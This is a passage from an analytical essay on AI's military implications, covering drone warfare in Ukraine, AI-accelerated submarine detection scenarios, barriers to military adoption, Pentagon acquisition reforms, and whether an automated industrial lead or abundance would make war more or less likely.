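Both sides need this speed because each keeps finding ways to stop the other's drones. Most small attack drones send video to a pilot by radio, so jamming can break the connection. Some units now fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. Others use software that keeps a drone heading for its chosen target after it loses contact with the pilot.

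Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remain imprecise. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. If a drone costs $1,000 without the module, $100,000 buys 100 drones, of which about 15 reach their targets. With the module, the same money buys about 77 drones, of which about 58 reach their targets. A small change to a cheap weapon can therefore almost quadruple the number that reach their targets for the same money.

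Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to supply several thousand within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each.

Three things explain much of the difference:

- Ukrainian drones use cheap parts, many of them Chinese, which American rules keep out of weapons. Labour is cheap too. One Ukrainian manufacturer pays its workers about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of American wages.
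- Developers test their drones in battle and get direct feedback from the units that fly them.
- Soldiers tolerate failure. One told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

Some obstacles remained even in wartime. Ukrainian commanders at first resisted both small attack drones and the fibre-optic versions because the drones seemed too crude, which gave Russia an early advantage. Ukraine also needed a complicated weapon, the F-16 fighter, and the first jets arrived 15 months after the United States agreed to the transfer. Pilots needed several more months to use them well.

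The United States can move quickly with simple weapons too. In summer 2025 it gave a small company a $30 million contract for an attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. Engineers had copied it from an Iranian drone, so they started with a proven design, as the wartime shipyards did.

AI has contributed less to this speed than cheap parts and quick approval have. Even the most advanced drones in Ukraine need at least one person to control them, and pilots take about three months to become minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. If software could fly a whole mission, the number of pilots would no longer limit how many drones an army can use. That may matter more than designing the next drone faster.

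### A century of submarine detection in ten years

A navy can't develop missile submarines by losing a few in battle and learning from the losses. The U.S. Navy plans to buy 12 Columbia-class submarines for about $126 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). Each costs about as much as ten million $1,000 drones. The submarines stay hidden with nuclear missiles on board, so that any country considering a nuclear attack on the United States knows it would face retaliation.

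The Navy bought the first submarine in 2021 and plans to buy the last in 2035. In February 2026, an admiral said the first was about two-thirds complete and would arrive in 2028 (Breaking Defense, 2026). The programme's official estimate is still March 2029, and GAO says officials won't change it until the shipyards show steady improvement. The submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date, partly because some parts came late. One supplier was due to deliver the turbine generators in November 2021, but the Navy later expected them in early 2025.

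Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on detecting submarines ten times faster. The next decade would then bring a century of progress at the old pace. If s is the speed-up, research in any later year reaches the level that people would otherwise have expected in:

2030 + s × (year − 2030)

The Navy expects Columbia submarines to remain in service through 2084. The table shows when detection research would reach the level otherwise expected by that year.

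| Speed-up from 2030 | Level reached in 2040 | Year research reaches the 2084 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2050 | 2057 |
| 3 | 2060 | 2048 |
| 5 | 2080 | 2041 |
| 10 | 2130 | 2035 |

If detection research sped up tenfold, it would reach its expected 2084 level in the year the Navy plans to buy its last Columbia submarine. A doubling would get it there 27 years early. Even that would matter, because the Navy has to choose a design decades before it knows which detection methods the submarine must evade.

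But even a century of research at the usual pace might not produce a working detector, because the ocean may hide submarines too well. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review called submarines on patrol "virtually undetectable". A tenfold speed-up is also a lot to assume. By the formula MacAskill and Moorhouse use, it would take about 600 times the research effort over the decade, and sensing research depends on experiments as well as calculation.

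Pruet and colleagues point to superconductors as one possible route. Superconducting sensors can detect the faint magnetic disturbance of a metal hull, but current ones need extreme cold. A material that superconducts at higher temperatures would make them easier to use at sea. By February 2026, AI had shown some promise in the search for such a material, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

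Even excellent magnetic sensors would have to cover an enormous area to find submarines. The magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a sensor has to be about 1,000 times as sensitive to detect a hull ten times as far away. To watch 10 million square kilometres of ocean, a country would need about 3.2 million sensors with a range of one kilometre, or about 32,000 with a range of ten kilometres. It would also have to power them, collect their data, replace the ones that fail and distinguish submarines from shipwrecks. Faster research would therefore threaten submarines much sooner if the country could also mass-produce drones to carry the sensors.

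Navies could respond in the meantime. AI might help them reduce the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull or build decoys. A detector that worked in 2040 might force the U.S. Navy to change its tactics without making its submarines useless. The United States also has nuclear missiles on land and on bombers.

Four OpenAI employees wrote the scenario. OpenAI sells AI for scientific research and benefits when governments take such possibilities seriously. The employees also argue that governments need better information from AI companies. But they offer the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast, and acknowledge there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

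### Why armed forces adopt slowly

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on whether armed forces can absorb it. He compared the forces to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who now studies AI policy, draws on two scholars. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation must change to use a technology widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that states gain a transformative military advantage by spreading a technology through their forces, not just by inventing it first. By these arguments, AI is slow to change armies, as electricity was slow to change factories, because each of its many possible uses requires new equipment, training and habits.

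Drones can be cheap to buy but require a lot of organisational change, the second of Horowitz's two barriers to adoption. In Iraq in 2006, American units paired Apache helicopters with drones, and their commander later said that mission success had risen from 80% to as much as 95%. In 2014 the Army began experimenting with pairing Apaches with an older drone, the Shadow, as a stopgap while it retired its old scout helicopters. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle, and helicopter crews were too busy to make good use of it. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war, but officers had little incentive to report failure, and the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler, who served in one of these squadrons, knows the case well, but it is only one case from one branch of the Army.

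He describes eight kinds of barrier and asks which would fall in a major war.

| Barrier | Example | What he expects in a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Image-recognition software performs about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army kept the Shadow for a decade | Resistance at first, then change |
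| Bureaucracy | Two separate offices managed the purchase of Switchblades | Much faster decisions |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | More output, but shortages of key parts |
| Testing | The Fire Scout took six years | Faster tests, with some minimum standard |
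| Integration | A warship's captain postponed an AI update during combat because he was unsure of it | Still difficult, however urgent |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps faster, but people still decide |

AI could help directly with some of these barriers, for example by checking contracts or finding substitutes for Chinese parts, but it would be less help with a captain who doesn't trust it. Most of Steckler's examples involve drones that need pilots, so they are weaker evidence about future systems that could operate and maintain themselves.

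Software has spread faster than drones. The American military uses a system called Maven to find targets. An official told a journalist that image recognition had raised the number of targets it could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. The two rates measure different things, since commanders don't want to strike every target they identify. But they suggest that the bottleneck was no longer finding targets but aircraft, munitions and human decisions. Steckler adds that the faster strikes didn't bring strategic success.

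### The Pentagon's push for speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. It calls for reinventing how the military operates rather than just adding AI to existing work. This followed a reform of weapons buying in November 2025. The Pentagon has put groups of related weapons under single executives and abolished a notoriously slow process for deciding what the forces need.

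These changes address real delays, but they came with cuts to the office that tests new weapons. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered the office to reduce its staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. Two former directors of testing warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most."

Past programmes support the warning. THAAD, a missile defence system, repeatedly failed tests in the 1990s, which its manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. The military first received it in 2008, 16 years after the contract. During the Second World War, the US Army rushed the B-29 bomber into production before finishing its tests and lost more of the planes to engine trouble than to enemy fire. The Switchblade drones performed poorly in Ukraine partly because earlier tests hadn't prepared them for heavy jamming.

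Steckler recommends letting soldiers test cheap drones in the field and throw away the bad ones, while testing complicated weapons more thoroughly, which would require more testers and ranges. AI could run many of the tests in simulation, which would shorten development without lowering the standard. But real tests often involve surprises that nobody thought to simulate. American marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes, and an enemy will look for similar tricks.

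### What a two-year lead would be worth

The largest military changes would come from an industrial explosion, if one happened. Binder points out that if automated economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. That country would also need few workers to make weapons and few soldiers to use them, so a small country could outproduce a much larger one.

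The size of this advantage depends on how fast the economy doubles:

| Conditions | Doubling time | Output advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's round figure | 12 months | 4.0 |
| Plants in emergency use, with construction delays | 14 months | 3.3 |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months | 2.3 |
| Emergency use, with delays and consumption | 26 months | 1.9 |
| Early build-out, if the first doubling takes four years | 48 months | 1.4 |

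The calculation also assumes that both countries start with equal industries. If the rival started with twice as much industry, a fourfold gain would leave the leader's industry only twice as large as the rival's.

A lead in production takes time to become a lead in weapons. Suppose two countries each have 100,000 missiles and make 10,000 a year. The leader's production starts doubling every year, and the rival's does the same two years later.

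| Years since the leader started | Leader's yearly output compared with rival's | Leader's stockpile compared with rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 | 4 times | 3.0 times |

In a short war, the stockpiles would matter most, and the leader would have only a small advantage after two years. In a long war that used up drones as quickly as Ukraine does, production would matter much more. The leader also has to choose between building weapons and building factories. If it switches to weapons early, its economy grows more slowly and the rival has a better chance of catching up.

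Nuclear weapons limit the value of the lead further, and Binder's essay doesn't discuss them. A country can deter an attack if enough of its warheads would survive and reach their targets, even if its enemy has four times as many tanks and drones. Suppose the country can launch 200 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the failures are independent, two would get through on average, and the leader would have only a 13% chance of stopping them all. A fourfold industrial lead therefore wouldn't make nuclear war safe for the leader, but a much longer lead could become more dangerous if it also produced reliable ways to find submarines and intercept missiles.

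Fear of such a lead could cause a war before any country had it. Pruet and colleagues write that if AI improves gradually, a country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. But if AI could suddenly give its rival a decisive advantage, the country might try to sabotage or destroy the rival's AI while it still could. Leaders would act on what they believe, so a false report of a breakthrough could be dangerous too.

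A rival could also take less drastic steps, such as stealing designs, buying robots from other countries, expanding its nuclear forces or joining an alliance. Latecomers can also copy methods that already work. All of these would shrink the advantage in the table, but they also make restraint difficult. Binder argues that if the United States gave up automated industry and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from starting.

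### Whether abundance could make war less attractive

Drexler draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if output could grow a thousandfold, countries would have much more to lose by fighting over their shares. He says they also couldn't be confident of winning a race, because they wouldn't know what rivals had developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would end.

His argument assumes that each doubling of resources is worth about the same to a government. Suppose two countries have equal resources, and one could gamble to get 90% of the total instead of half. If the gamble fails, it keeps only a tenth of what it has today. If the total won't grow, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of failure is below 20%. That limit falls to 11% if peace would bring tenfold growth, and to 6% if peace would bring thousandfold growth.

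So abundance makes the gamble less attractive, but a government sure of winning might still take it. The argument also assumes that governments care about how much they have. Many care more about being stronger than their rivals, and growth doesn't change that. Drexler accepts that abundance alone doesn't provide security. Countries would also need defences that work and a way to verify that others aren't preparing to attack.

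He expects greater implementation capacity to help with both. Countries could agree to quickly deploy enough defensive systems to make attacking pointless. They wouldn't have to agree today, because planners could prepare the option while the competition continues.

More capacity doesn't automatically favour the defender, though. Suppose stopping a $1,000 attack drone takes two $2,000 interceptors. The defender then has to spend four dollars for every dollar the attacker spends, and that ratio stays the same if factories on both sides become a thousand times as productive. Capacity would help the defender more if AI made interceptors much cheaper than the weapons they stop, or if it went into defences whose cost doesn't rise with every extra drone, such as buried power lines.

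Faster production also makes verification harder. A factory that makes 10,000 interceptors a month might be able to switch to attack drones. If inspectors came every three months, it could make 30,000 attack drones between visits. Drexler suggests automated monitoring that would report specific threats while keeping other information secret. Governments would have to agree on who built the monitoring system and what it could report. If those negotiations took as long as most arms treaties do, the factories might run for years before monitoring began.
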